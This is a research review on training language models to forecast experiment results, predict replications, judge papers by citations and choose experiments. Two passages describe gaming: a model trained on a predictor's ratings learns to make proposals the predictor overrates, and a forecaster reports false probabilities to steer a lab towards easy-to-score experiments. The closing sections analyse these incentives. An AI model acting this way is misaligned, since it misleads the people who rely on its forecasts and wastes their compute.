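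Training improved forecasts of loss curves. A Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters, trained on 8,727 public runs, scored 0.73 on runs that trained a model from scratch and 0.71 on fine-tuning runs, about level with the best general-purpose models. When forecasting rewards, none of the trained models in this comparison did better than repeating the last value, and training on more runs made their forecasts worse. A 2-billion-parameter version scored 0.72 on 129 newer runs, but a conventional statistical model built from decision trees scored 0.76, so a language model may not be necessary for this kind of forecast.

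Much of a trained forecaster's skill can come from having seen closely related runs. The researchers retrained Zhang and colleagues' model on their own data, and its score fell from 0.79 to 0.28 when they left out runs from the same sweep, a group of runs that differ in only a few settings. A lab's records may therefore help much more with a variation of a familiar experiment than with a new kind of method.

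### When text and code add something to the curve

On 200 of the benchmark's runs, neither the description nor the code consistently improved forecasts that already used the curve and the numerical settings. Most of this text was not specific to the run. It was more useful when the early results were noisy or misleading. It raised Opus 5's score on rewards from 0.33 to 0.43, and cut its error by about a third on runs whose early results came mostly from the warm-up period, when the learning rate is still rising. But on fine-tuning runs, the text lowered Opus 5's score by 0.19.

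The clearest benefit came when a change had not yet taken effect. The researchers trained 72 small models and, in half of them, froze part of the model after the first 20% of the run, so the early curves could not show the effect. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 correctly predicted which run would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. Picking whichever run was ahead at the time was right in 46% of pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol also predicted that freezing would raise the loss by 0.098, close to the actual 0.116. But all 36 pairs tested the same change with different settings and random starting points, and freezing part of a model unsurprisingly makes it worse. Opus 5 was right in 73% of 33 pairs that tested a subtler change to how the learning rate falls near the end of training.

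Past runs helped more consistently than descriptions did. Adding the full curves of the three most similar runs to the prompt cut GPT-5.6 Sol's error on loss curves by 39%. A numerical program given the same three runs did about as well, scoring 0.82 compared with 0.80. Language models are therefore most likely to be worth using when no past run is similar enough, or when the most similar runs are misleading, as they were for Muon on Nanochat.

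## Can it predict which findings will replicate or be taken up by others?

A lab choosing which experiments to run relies on other people's published findings, some of which are wrong. Other researchers may later repeat the work and get a different result, or they may build on it or ignore it. A developer can use whether a finding replicates, or whether others build on it, as a training label. These labels take longer to arrive than benchmark scores, but they do not come from the original authors, who usually wanted their own method to win.

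### How well people predict replications

To replicate a finding, researchers test the same question on new data. Psychologists and economists have done this for large batches of published findings, and in four of these projects other researchers could bet on the results beforehand. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled the forecasts for 103 findings. The forecasters could read each original paper and the plan for its replication. They answered a survey, then had up to two weeks to trade contracts that paid out if the finding replicated. A forecast counts as right if it gave a finding that replicated more than a 50% chance of doing so, or one that didn't less than 50%.

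| Project | Findings | Replicated | Markets right | Surveys right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility Project: Psychology | 40 | 38% | 70% | 58% |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2 (psychology) | 24 | 46% | 75% | 67% |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% |
| All four | 103 | 49% | 73% | 66% |

In economics, predicting that every finding would replicate would have done as well as the market. In the first psychology project, predicting that every finding would fail to replicate would have beaten the survey. The forecasters were also too optimistic. The average market price was 63%, but only 49% of the findings replicated.

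Much of what they knew may have come from the original paper's p-value. Suppose a study reported p = 0.05 and the true effect is exactly as large as the study measured. A new study of the same size is then as likely to find a smaller effect as a larger one, so it has a 50% chance of reaching p < 0.05 again. If the original p-value was 0.005, the chance is about 80%. Real replications differ from this example because published effects are often larger than the true ones and replicators usually collect more data, but a forecaster can still learn a lot from the p-value.

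Simple statistical rules have matched the experts at predicting replication. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.216 for a statistical measure called predictive power and 0.220 for prediction markets. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, the organisers set each market's opening price from the p-value. These opening prices were right 76% of the time, and the closing prices, after trading, were right 69% of the time. The drop may be due to chance, but trading clearly did not help much. A language model that predicts replications therefore has to beat these rules as well as the experts.

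The largest project so far is SCORE, which ran from 2019 to 2026 with funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), researchers tried to replicate 164 papers and succeeded with 49% of them, and the effects in the new data were less than half their original size. People made forecasts for 3,000 papers, but *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* had only 37 replications to check them against. Prediction markets were right 73% of the time and structured group discussions 68%, each with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

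### What automated forecasters have achieved

SCORE also paid three teams to build automated forecasters. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that these systems matched the general pattern of expert judgments modestly well but could not distinguish findings that replicated from those that did not.

The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that coordinated SCORE's replications, then invited anyone to try predicting replications in its *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025). Ten teams received hundreds of past replication outcomes to develop their methods, which could be language models or any other software. They then forecast whether 132 new claims would replicate. One claim, with a p-value of 0.006, was that people who see more conflict between their goals feel more pressed for time. The outcomes were still unpublished,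 so no model could have read them. Every team did worse than it would have by answering 50% for every claim.

The organisers released those outcomes as extra training data and ran two more rounds:

| Round | Claims | Replicated | Teams that beat 50% on every claim | Replication rate, top fifth minus bottom fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 52% | 0 of 10 | 4 points |
| 2 | 130 | 55% | 15 of 15 | 45 points |
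| 3 | 41 | 46% | 8 of 15 | 32 points |

The last column compares the claims that teams rated most likely to replicate with those they rated least likely. It shows a large improvement after the first round. The extra 132 outcomes may have helped, but seven of the fifteen teams in the second round were new, and nobody tested how the same systems would have performed without the new data. The table also uses each team's best set of forecasts, chosen once the outcomes were known, which inflates the results for every round.

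The claims in the third round came from a different project, on health behaviour. According to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*, the teams still ranked the claims fairly well, but their probabilities were too high, possibly because they had learned from rounds in which more claims replicated. This is a real example of the problem of changing success rates described in the section on training. A lab that only wants to know which of several findings is safest to build on could still use the ranking. With 41 claims, though, a difference of about 0.06 in Brier score could easily be due to chance.

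According to the preprint *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, when one claim in a pair had replicated and the other had not, a typical team in the second round gave the replicated claim a higher score 66% of the time. Human forecasters in SCORE did so 76% of the time, but on different claims. The best automated systems matched or beat earlier efforts, depending on which claims were used for the comparison. According to *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results*, the organisers still want Brier scores consistently below 0.20 before anyone relies on such forecasts.

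### Simulating the people in the experiment

For studies of human behaviour, a language model can also take the place of the participants. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) had four models answer the questions from 14 Many Labs 2 studies, 1,000 times for each version of an experiment. They then ran the original statistical test on the answers. If the effect appeared, they counted this as a prediction that the study would replicate.

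Their main result is an F1 score of 77% for a small model, Mistral 7B. F1 combines the share of predicted replications that were real with the share of real replications that the model predicted. This score covers only the 11 studies for which the model gave usable answers, and its two components imply that seven of those had replicated. Predicting that all 11 would replicate would have given an F1 of 78%. Mistral was right about eight of them, one more than that rule. It was also the best of several models and settings. The results of Many Labs 2 had been public since 2018, so they may have been in the models' training data.

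The simulated participants' answers also varied too little. An effect size is usually the difference between two groups divided by how much individuals vary, so it becomes very large when answers barely vary. Saynova and colleagues got effects as large as 21.6 with settings that made the answers less random, while no effect in the human studies exceeded 2.

A much larger study, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (*Nature*, 2026), gives better evidence. GPT-4 simulated how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments with 469 measured effects. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. This also held for experiments that had not appeared anywhere by the model's knowledge cutoff. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by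 Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85. On a second set of 606 effects from 15 very large studies, the correlation was lower but similar to that of expert forecasters.

GPT-4 consistently overestimated effect sizes. If it overestimates by roughly the same factor each time, a developer could estimate that factor from past experiments and divide the predictions by it. Dividing every prediction by the same positive number would not change the correlation.

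This success is weak evidence that language models can predict machine-learning research. A language model can imitate people who answer surveys because it has learned from an enormous amount of text by people like them, but it has no comparable way to imitate a training run.

### Checking the original data is a different test

Reproducibility means getting the same result from the same data, while replicability means getting it from new data. A finding can reproduce but fail to replicate if the original sample was unusual. In SCORE, 74% of reanalysed papers reproduced at least approximately, compared with a replication rate of 49%. The Center for Open Science reports that the project's measures of credibility were only weakly related to each other.

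Language models can already do much of this checking. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, June 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 180 studies. The model was given each study's main claim and its data, or data from a later replication if only those were available, and it wrote and ran its own analysis. It produced an estimate for 169 studies, reaching the original conclusion in 80% but closely matching the original effect size in only 24%. On 82 studies that human analysts had also checked, the model agreed with the original conclusion 95% of the time, compared with 83% for the humans. The model may have agreed more often because it followed the original paper more closely than the humans, who chose their own methods.

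This kind of checking could produce thousands of labels. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro ran a language model on the data and code behind 4,452 economics articles, and it flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices (*An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, 2026). But a forecaster trained on such labels would learn to predict which papers contain mistakes or leave out details. Since the measures are only weakly related, the forecaster might not learn much about which findings are true of the world.

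### Reproductions in machine learning

In machine learning the two tests overlap, because repeating an experiment often means training a new model on the same data. Researchers have been repeating experiments on a small scale for years. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), Raff tried to reproduce 255 papers without using the original code. He succeeded with 162, meaning that his own code confirmed at least 75% of the paper's claims. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) describes 22 attempts, of which six succeeded and five partly succeeded. Results do not always hold even when the code and data are available. *CORE-Bench* (2024) counts 28 such attempts from a reproducibility competition, ten of which succeeded only in part.

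These studies are almost sets of resolvable questions. Raff recorded features of every paper and tested which were associated with success. But he anonymised the published data, so a developer cannot match the outcomes to papers for a language model to read. The 2024 study linked outcomes to problems such as unstated random seeds, but its 22 cases are far too few to train on.

AI agents have since made reproduction much faster. In July 2026, the AI company Hugging Face began a challenge in which people used coding agents to check papers from ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. A language model split the papers into 35,908 claims, and an automated judge graded the participants' 6,816 reports. About half of the papers had at least one verified claim, 266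 were reproduced completely, and 23% had at least one falsified or contested claim.

No published project seems to have used these verdicts to train a forecaster. One obstacle is that the verdicts are not always reliable. For 242 papers, separate teams reached conflicting results. An agent can also fail to reproduce a sound result through its own mistakes, as *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows. It took one result from each of 100 recent papers and set in advance how close an agent had to come, as a resolvable question requires. Even when the original code, data and trained model had been released, the best agent reproduced only 41% of the results. Failed attempts used an average of 29% of the available computing time, so most of the agents gave up early.

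A successful reproduction is therefore a much more reliable label than a failed one. But if a developer kept only the successes, the training set would contain almost no failures, like one built from published papers. It would be better to also keep failures that several independent attempts agree on. The ICML challenge averaged about three reports per paper, so this should be possible for some of its claims.

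### Training on citations

Citations provide far more labels. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, March 2026) introduced "reinforcement learning from community feedback." The team made 720,341 pairs of papers from 2.1 million published through 2024. The two papers in each pair came from the same field and year, but one had many more citations. This matching keeps a model from predicting correctly just by choosing the older paper or the one from the larger field.

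They first trained a judge model to reason about the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers and predict which has more citations. Training used GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. In one pair from July 2025, the judge correctly chose a paper on a training algorithm over one on generating practice data, on the grounds that algorithms stay useful for longer. As before, the tests count an answer only if it stays the same when the order of the papers is reversed.

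| Test of the 30-billion-parameter judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers through 2024 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Physics citations, after training only on computer science | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| Review scores at ICLR, a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the first test without special training, and on the computer science pairs it scored 87.5% to the judge's 83.5%. As with forecasts of world events, using a stronger general model can improve accuracy about as much as the training does. But the judge also improved on papers published after its base model's release, so its gains did not come only from recalling which papers became famous.

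Tong and colleagues then used a judge to train a second model, which reads a recent paper and writes several follow-up research ideas, each with a title and abstract. The judge compares every idea with every other, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. In a group of eight, for example, an idea that won five of its seven comparisons would get about 0.71.

After this training, three leading language models preferred the larger proposer's ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. But the figure was still 73.0% when an untrained model acted as the judge during training. Since 50% would mean no improvement, citations accounted for only about a quarter of the gain. On papers from after the training period, the figures were 83.0% and 70.5%, so citations accounted for closer to two fifths.

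Nobody carried out any of the ideas. The judge learned from real outcomes, but the proposer's reward is the judge's opinion of an untested idea, and the final score is the opinion of other language models. Si and colleagues' 43 projects showed that ratings of an idea can fall a lot after someone carries it out.

### What a citation measures

Citations partly reflect the authors' fame, as Trehan and Chopra warned, and partly fashion, because a paper on a popular topic has more potential readers. Tong and colleagues tested for the effect of fame by comparing papers linked to the same researcher and published in the same quarter on similar topics. Training still improved accuracy by roughly 8 to 12 percentage points on this test and on another with closely matched topics, so author names cannot explain all of the gain.

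It is harder to rule out that the judge learned what makes a paper popular. This could explain its improvement on review scores and online attention equally well, though Tong and colleagues treat that improvement as evidence that the judge learned something general about scientific value. The trained judge was slightly better at predicting online attention than at predicting citations, but the two were tested on different sets of papers.

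Letting the judge read abstracts is also a problem, because an abstract usually reports the results or at least hints at how good they are, whereas research judgment means choosing before anyone has them. A smaller benchmark of research taste left out the results. The researchers took 38 papers from early 2024 on using reinforcement learning to improve reasoning in language models, and ranked them by how quickly each gained citations over its first 15 months. A model summarised each paper's core idea, and other models chose between pairs of summaries. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally ineffective at predicting the ranking. Longer summaries of the methods did not help much.

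The task may still be possible. Thirty-eight papers are too few to detect a modest skill. The papers were also all on one narrow topic and had at least 20 citations, which made the differences between them harder to predict. None of the models had trained on citations. A fairer test of Tong and colleagues' method would be to train a judge on summaries without results and measure how much of its accuracy remained.

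Slow recognition causes a different kind of error. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers gain few citations at first and become influential years later. A judge trained on early citation counts would learn to reject such papers. Waiting longer to count citations would give better labels, but fewer of them would postdate the model's knowledge cutoff.

### How many verdicts there are, and how long they take

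| Source of labels | Labelled cases | Time to a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Four replication projects with markets | 103 findings | Over two years for the earliest forecasts |
| Three rounds of the replication challenge | 303 claims | Years; SCORE, the source of most of them, ran for seven |
| Survey experiments and very large studies | 1,075 effects | As long as the experiment takes |
| Raff's reproductions | 255 papers | Attempts spread over 2012–2017 |
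| ICML challenge | Up to 35,908 claims from 2,226 papers | 19 days |
| Citation pairs | 720,341 | A year or more after publication |

Fewer labels are usable. Most of the replication outcomes are now public, so they will probably be in future models' training data. Nearly all of the citation pairs involve papers that may already be in current models' training data. Tong and colleagues had 904 pairs from 2025 for a clean test on newer papers.

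The ICML challenge is the most promising source for machine learning because each year's conference brings thousands of untested papers. A developer could collect forecasts as soon as the papers appear and score them within weeks. That would train a model to judge which results are sound, but not whether they were worth the compute.

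## Do better predictions lead to better choices of experiments?

A forecaster can predict nearly every experiment correctly and still give a lab poor advice about which ones to run. Suppose one candidate experiment has a 97% chance of success. Predicting success will almost always earn a good score, but the lab will rarely learn anything from the result. Another candidate has a 50% chance, and the lab will build its next year of work on the method if it succeeds. This may be the experiment the lab most needs to run, even though nobody can forecast its result well.

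### What an experiment is worth

The value of information is how much better a decision turns out, on average, when the person making it sees a result first:

V = E[max over a of E(u | a, y)] − max over a of E(u | a).

Here a is an action the lab could take, u is the payoff, y is the result of the experiment, and E is an average weighted by the lab's beliefs. The lab acts after seeing the result in the first term and without seeing it in the second. The experiment is worth running if V exceeds its cost.

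Suppose the lab must decide whether to use a new method in a large training run. It gains 10 units if the method works, loses 10 if it fails, and gains nothing if it leaves the method out. If the method has a 97% chance of working, using it untested is worth 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 10 = 9.4 on average. A perfectly reliable small test would let the lab avoid the failures and raise the average to 0.97 × 10 = 9.7, so the test is worth only 0.3. If the chance is 50%, using the method untested is worth 0 on average, and the same test is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5.

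| Chance that the method works | Loss if it fails | Best achievable average Brier score | Value of a perfect test | Value of a test that is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 10 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 70% | 10 | 0.21 | 3 | 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 0.25 | 5 | 3 |
| 97% | 1,000 | 0.03 | 9.7 | 1.8 |

In the first row, the less reliable test is worthless because the method would still have an 89% chance of working after a bad result, so the lab would use the method anyway. The last row shows that a very likely result can be worth checking if the alternative would be a disaster. An uncertain result can be worth nothing if the lab would do the same thing whatever happened, or if the uncertainty is only random noise between runs.

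Good forecasts still matter because the formula depends on them. If a lab believed a method had a 97% chance of working when the real chance was 50%, it would skip a test worth 5 units. But the lab also has to know what is at stake and how each possible result would change its beliefs, and training on forecasts alone doesn't teach either of these.

### Picking the candidate with the best predicted score

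Most AI research agents face a simpler choice, because each program they run is an attempt at the final product. They mainly need to know which program will score highest.

Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, tested whether a language model could choose which experiment to run. Their agent had 24 hours on one H200 chip to solve a machine-learning task by writing and running programs. At each step it wrote 15 candidate programs, and a language model compared them in pairs in a knockout tournament, using the scores of earlier programs as evidence. The agent ran only the winner. In another version, the language model first spent five minutes on pilot experiments, such as training on part of the data.

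On 20 tasks, the average score was 0.684 when candidates were chosen at random, 0.711 when the model chose without pilots, and 0.729 when it chose with them. A score of 0 is the worst result by any agent, and 1 is the best published result. With or without pilots, the model's choices led to the original agent's final score in about 15 hours. The same model wrote and judged the candidates, so the gain did not come from adding a stronger model. But the evidence is only just statistically significant. On a randomly chosen task, a run with pilots beat a run with random selection about 59% of the time, and the lower bound of the 95% interval was 50.2%.

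To estimate the upper limit for this kind of selection, the team also ran all 15 candidates at every step and kept the best, without counting the extra compute. That scored 0.748, so selection with pilots achieved about 70% of the possible gain. Even perfect selection would have added only 0.064, which suggests that the agent's next big improvement has to come from better candidates or from looking further ahead when choosing which ones to build on.

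In a separate test on pairs of programs from earlier runs, three leading models picked the better program 65–67% of the time by reading alone. An agent that could run pilots was right 79% of the time when given five minutes and 84% when given four hours. A short experiment helped much more than switching between models. In the main test, runs in which the selector chose better candidates also tended to finish with higher scores (correlation 0.55). This supports the claim that better predictions lead to better research results, but Foster and colleagues did not train the selector. Lin and colleagues note that records of past experiments also improved the selection of promising changes in Wang and colleagues' study, but Wang and colleagues did not train their model either.

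These studies also test one small part of a researcher's job. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* notes that its test involves a single decision, made after a fifth of the compute budget has been used. A person managing experiments also decides when to check on a run, whether to restart it with a changed setting, and how to use the compute freed by stopping it.

### Ranking their own ideas

Models seem to be worse at choosing among experiments they have designed themselves. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments, set a passing threshold for each, forecast each one's chance of passing and ranked the five. Each model did this once alone and once as a team of copies. Separate AI agents then attempted all 415 experiments and completed 412. Running even the lowest-ranked experiments is valuable because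 a lab usually never finds out what its rejected experiments would have shown.

The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192, compared with 0.240 for always predicting the average pass rate. The rankings were less useful. Three language models judged the finished experiments, and the experiment a model had ranked first was the one the judges valued most of its five in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But choosing the experiment the model had written first worked about as well, trailing by 3 percentage points (95% interval for the difference: −8 to 15). Models ranked their ideas largely in the order they had written them, and usually began with obvious follow-ups to the paper.

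They also tended to favour experiments that would pass. The top-ranked experiment passed its threshold 47% of the time and the bottom-ranked one 29%. Passing is a poor measure of value, partly because it depends on how strict the threshold is. Among experiments judged sound, 25% of those by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol passed, compared with 52% of those by Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. The two OpenAI models usually required the whole confidence interval to clear the threshold, while the Claude models rarely did.

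In one case, four sets of proposals included the same idea, and the reviewers thought that all four results supported it. Three of the proposals required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth required 8 and failed. Overall, half of the sound experiments that failed still gave informative evidence, and a fifth of those that passed were inconclusive. A developer who rewarded models for the share of their experiments that passed would mostly teach them to set low thresholds.

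Strictness affects forecasting scores too. On their own experiments, GPT-6 Astra had a Brier score of 0.120 and Fable 5.1 had 0.222, and most of this difference comes from their thresholds. 20% of Astra's experiments passed and 55% of Fable's did, so always predicting the pass rate would have scored 0.16 for Astra and 0.25 for Fable.

Language models made all of these judgments, and the models being tested had been told that every experiment would run. They might have ranked the experiments more carefully if their rankings had determined which ones ran.

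### Directing a series of experiments

In TasteVal, a model's choices determine what it learns next. Jaffe and Sherburn allowed each attempt 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip, and at least two of their 24 experts tried each of the eight tasks. A model that took 20 hours to reach a score that the best expert attempt took all 40 hours to reach would have a compute multiplier of 2. Opus 5.5's result of 2.3, described earlier, is a compute multiplier. Its average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

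Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks so that scoring would usually take less than ten minutes and have little noise. On four tasks they also hid the scoring rule, so the model had to invent its own measure of progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop is statistically significant with only four tasks, and the experts did not attempt the harder version. Still, many researchers work without a clear score, so the result of 2.3 may not apply to them.

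Prediction should help on these tasks, because a researcher who already knows how an experiment will turn out can use the compute for something less certain. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the benchmark. Recent models' errors are about halfway between the error from repeating the last score and the smallest error that random variation would allow. But prediction errors have fallen gradually since 2023, while the compute multiplier's doubling time dropped from 14 months to three at the end of 2025, so better score prediction is unlikely to be the main reason for the recent jump.

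TasteVal also gives the model its problem, so it doesn't test the model's ability to choose one, which is a large part of research judgment. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models write over 90,000 research proposals from papers published through 2025, then compared them with papers from 2026. The proposals covered the ideas in those papers only about 18% as well as the papers covered one another's. Although a good idea need not match other people's work, experts who did not know the source gave the lowest ratings to proposals that matched no paper.

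### Models trained to predict, then tested on choosing

Two studies from October 2026 trained models on research outcomes and then measured their choices. The first, *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand et al., 2026), used biology hypotheses, such as whether a particular drug lowers the activity of a particular gene in cancer cells. A model read up to 16 related results and gave the probability that the hypothesis was true. Half of the hypotheses were true, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had Brier scores no better than always answering 50%. The team trained three versions of Qwen3-30B on past outcomes, two of them with a Brier reward. All three beat that baseline, and the best scored 0.177.

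They then hid the 16 results and had models choose which to see first. They measured the benefit as a reduction in uncertainty, using the formula

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This measure gives 1 bit of uncertainty for a probability of 50% and 0.19 bits for 97%. When the team simply asked the trained model to choose an experiment, it did no better than the untrained ones. None of the models asked this way gained more than 0.062 bits from the first result, compared with 0.023 bits for a random choice.

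The trained model helped only when software used its probabilities to calculate the value of each experiment:

1. The forecaster gives the probability that the experiment will have a positive result.
2. A second model, trained on past results, makes up a plausible positive result and a plausible negative one.
3. The forecaster gives a new probability for the main hypothesis after each made-up result.
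4. The software averages the remaining uncertainty, weighted by the probability from the first step, and picks the experiment that leaves the least.

This gained 0.155 bits, about 2.5 times as much as the best model that was simply asked to choose. In this study, better predictions led to better choices only when software applied a rule for the value of information.

The size of the advantage is less certain. Igoe and colleagues measured information using another version of their own trained model, so their method targeted something close to the measure. When they instead compared the probability each method gave to the correct conclusion, theirs was only slightly ahead of Opus 5. The main comparison also did not apply the same calculation to an untrained forecaster, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the training.

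The second study, *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026), was in machine learning. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 497,056 programs and their outputs, including error messages and scores. The model then helped an agent choose among four candidate programs at each step. On 17 tasks, the agent's average position on competition leaderboards rose from the 45th percentile to the 50th when it ran the program with the highest predicted score. It rose to the 52nd when programs with uncertain predictions got a bonus, which encouraged the agent to try programs the model might have underestimated.

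However, this gain may be weak evidence of better research judgment. The share of attempts that ended with a valid submission also rose, from 84% to 98% in the version with the bonus. If invalid attempts counted as zero, valid ones averaged about the 54th percentile before and the 53rd after. In that case, the whole improvement could have come from avoiding programs that crash or run out of time, though some of the additional valid attempts may have been on harder tasks. Ko and colleagues also used the same 17 tasks for training and testing.

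In two studies, researchers have tested whether training models on predictions improves their choices, but only with small or mid-sized models choosing from lists in narrow settings. Neither study shows that the training would help a leading model choose which research problems to work on.

### Rewarding the experiments themselves

Opus 5.5 outperformed the experts in TasteVal without any known training on research forecasts. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that labs may not yet be training for experimental taste directly, in which case taste has improved as a side effect of other training. A lab that wanted to improve it further could skip forecasts and reward a model for how well its proposed experiments turn out. This would train the choice of experiments directly, without a separate rule for turning predictions into choices.

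Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, tried this with Qwen3-30B. The model proposed improvements to two training programs, one that taught a small model mathematics and one that trained a small language model from scratch. Software then implemented and ran every proposal, using up to 1,024 chips at once. On the mathematics task, the average accuracy from its proposals rose from 25% to 34%, with failed runs counted as zero, but the best proposal in each round did not improve. On the language model task, two simple changes made up 51 of 128 proposals at the start and 119 at the end.

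The reward encouraged this because it scored each result separately, with no credit for variety or for what the lab learns from an unsuccessful experiment. Suppose one idea always gains 1 unit and another has a 5% chance of gaining 10. The safe idea has the higher average reward, 1 compared with 0.5. But a lab that tried 128 different ideas of the risky kind would almost certainly find at least one that gained 10.

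Si and colleagues got better results than with reinforcement learning by showing leading models the earlier outcomes and asking for new ideas, without training the models. Within ten rounds, this raised accuracy on the mathematics task from the original program's 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the best result by students in a Stanford course. The comparison with reinforcement learning is unfair because these models were stronger than Qwen3-30B, but the improvement shows that the earlier outcomes contained useful information that the reward did not convey.

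Cost is the other obstacle. Lin and colleagues estimate that a typical training setup would need 25,600 proposals. Running each one would take 45 hours on a B200 chip, so running them all would take 1,152,000 hours and cost over $16 million.

### Using predicted results as the reward

A model that predicts results can greatly reduce the number of experiments this training requires. Si and colleagues suggested this approach in 2025 after seeing how long people took to carry out 43 research ideas. In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) compared training with real and predicted rewards for agents with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. An unmodified copy of the agent's base model predicted the score of each program the agent wrote. In one version, the team also ran about 10% of the groups of programs and used the results to correct the predictions.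 The table gives average leaderboard percentiles on tasks the agents had not trained on.

| Reward | 4B: GPU-hours | 4B: MLE-Dojo | 4B: DSBench | 9B: GPU-hours | 9B: MLE-Dojo | 9B: DSBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 7.3 | 17.1 | – | 9.6 | 23.9 |
| Real results | 883 | 15.2 | 25.7 | 1,174 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| Predictions only | 269 | 12.9 | 23.1 | 330 | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| Predictions corrected with real results | 286 | 16.4 | 28.8 | 349 | 21.6 | 32.8 |

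Yang and colleagues found that training on predictions alone gave 56–71% of the improvement that training on real results gave, with less than a third of the compute. Adding a few real results to the predictions beat training on real results by one to three points, though this lead needs to be replicated. Their predictor had no special training, so a better one might help further.

The real results also keep the model from exploiting the predictor's mistakes. When Lin and colleagues trained a model on GPT-6 Sol's predictions without updating the records in the predictor's prompt, the predictor's accuracy at choosing the better of two proposals fell from 72% to 37%, worse than guessing. The model had learned to make proposals that GPT-6 Sol overrated. Adding the results of the highest-rated proposals to the records kept accuracy at 61%.

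With these updates, 200 real runs were enough to train a model whose proposals improved standard language models by 0.017 bits per byte on average, compared with 0.006 for GPT-6 Sol with 300 records in its prompt. Training also doubled the average gain from the best of four proposals, from 0.011 to 0.023. Lin and colleagues rewarded variety and penalized repetition, which may be why their model avoided the narrowing that Si and colleagues saw. The whole project cost about $56,000.

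For quick experiments with a clear score, rewarding a model for the results of its proposals, whether real or predicted, trains research judgment more directly than rewarding its forecasts. But it requires software that can carry out the proposals and measure whether they worked. Training on forecasts can use existing results, including results from experiments that took months or needed human participants. It also produces probabilities that a lab can check and use to calculate the value of an experiment, provided the model reports them honestly when the lab uses them to choose what to run. None of these studies trained copies of one model in both ways, with equal compute, and compared the experiments the copies chose.

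## What goes wrong when the forecasts decide which experiments are run?

Most of the training described so far scores forecasts against outcomes that would have become known whatever the forecaster said. But when a lab uses the forecasts to choose its experiments, it never learns how the skipped ones would have turned out, so it can't score the forecasts for them. A forecaster can then improve its score by steering the lab towards experiments that are easy to predict.

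### How a false forecast can pay

Suppose method A has a 60% chance of working and method B has a 5% chance. The lab runs whichever method gets the higher forecast and scores that forecast with the Brier score. If the forecasts are honest, the lab runs A, and the expected loss is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the forecaster reports 0% for A and 5% for B, the lab runs B, and the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The forecaster isn't penalized for the false forecast because A never runs, but the lab uses its compute on the worse method.

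The incentive comes from p(1 − p), the part of the expected Brier score that no forecaster can reduce. It is largest at 50%, so the score penalizes choosing uncertain experiments, which are often the ones a lab would learn most from. Checking calibration wouldn't reveal the problem, because the lab can only check the 5% forecast for B, which is accurate.

Economists met this problem in decision markets, which Robin Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, traces to his own 1999 article. Traders bet on how each option would turn out, the decision maker picks the option with the best forecast, and the bets on the other options are cancelled. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that such markets can reward false forecasts. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) strengthen this result in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. They prove that for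 any ordinary scoring rule that meets mild conditions, some way of choosing between options makes even the forecast for the chosen option score best when it is wrong.

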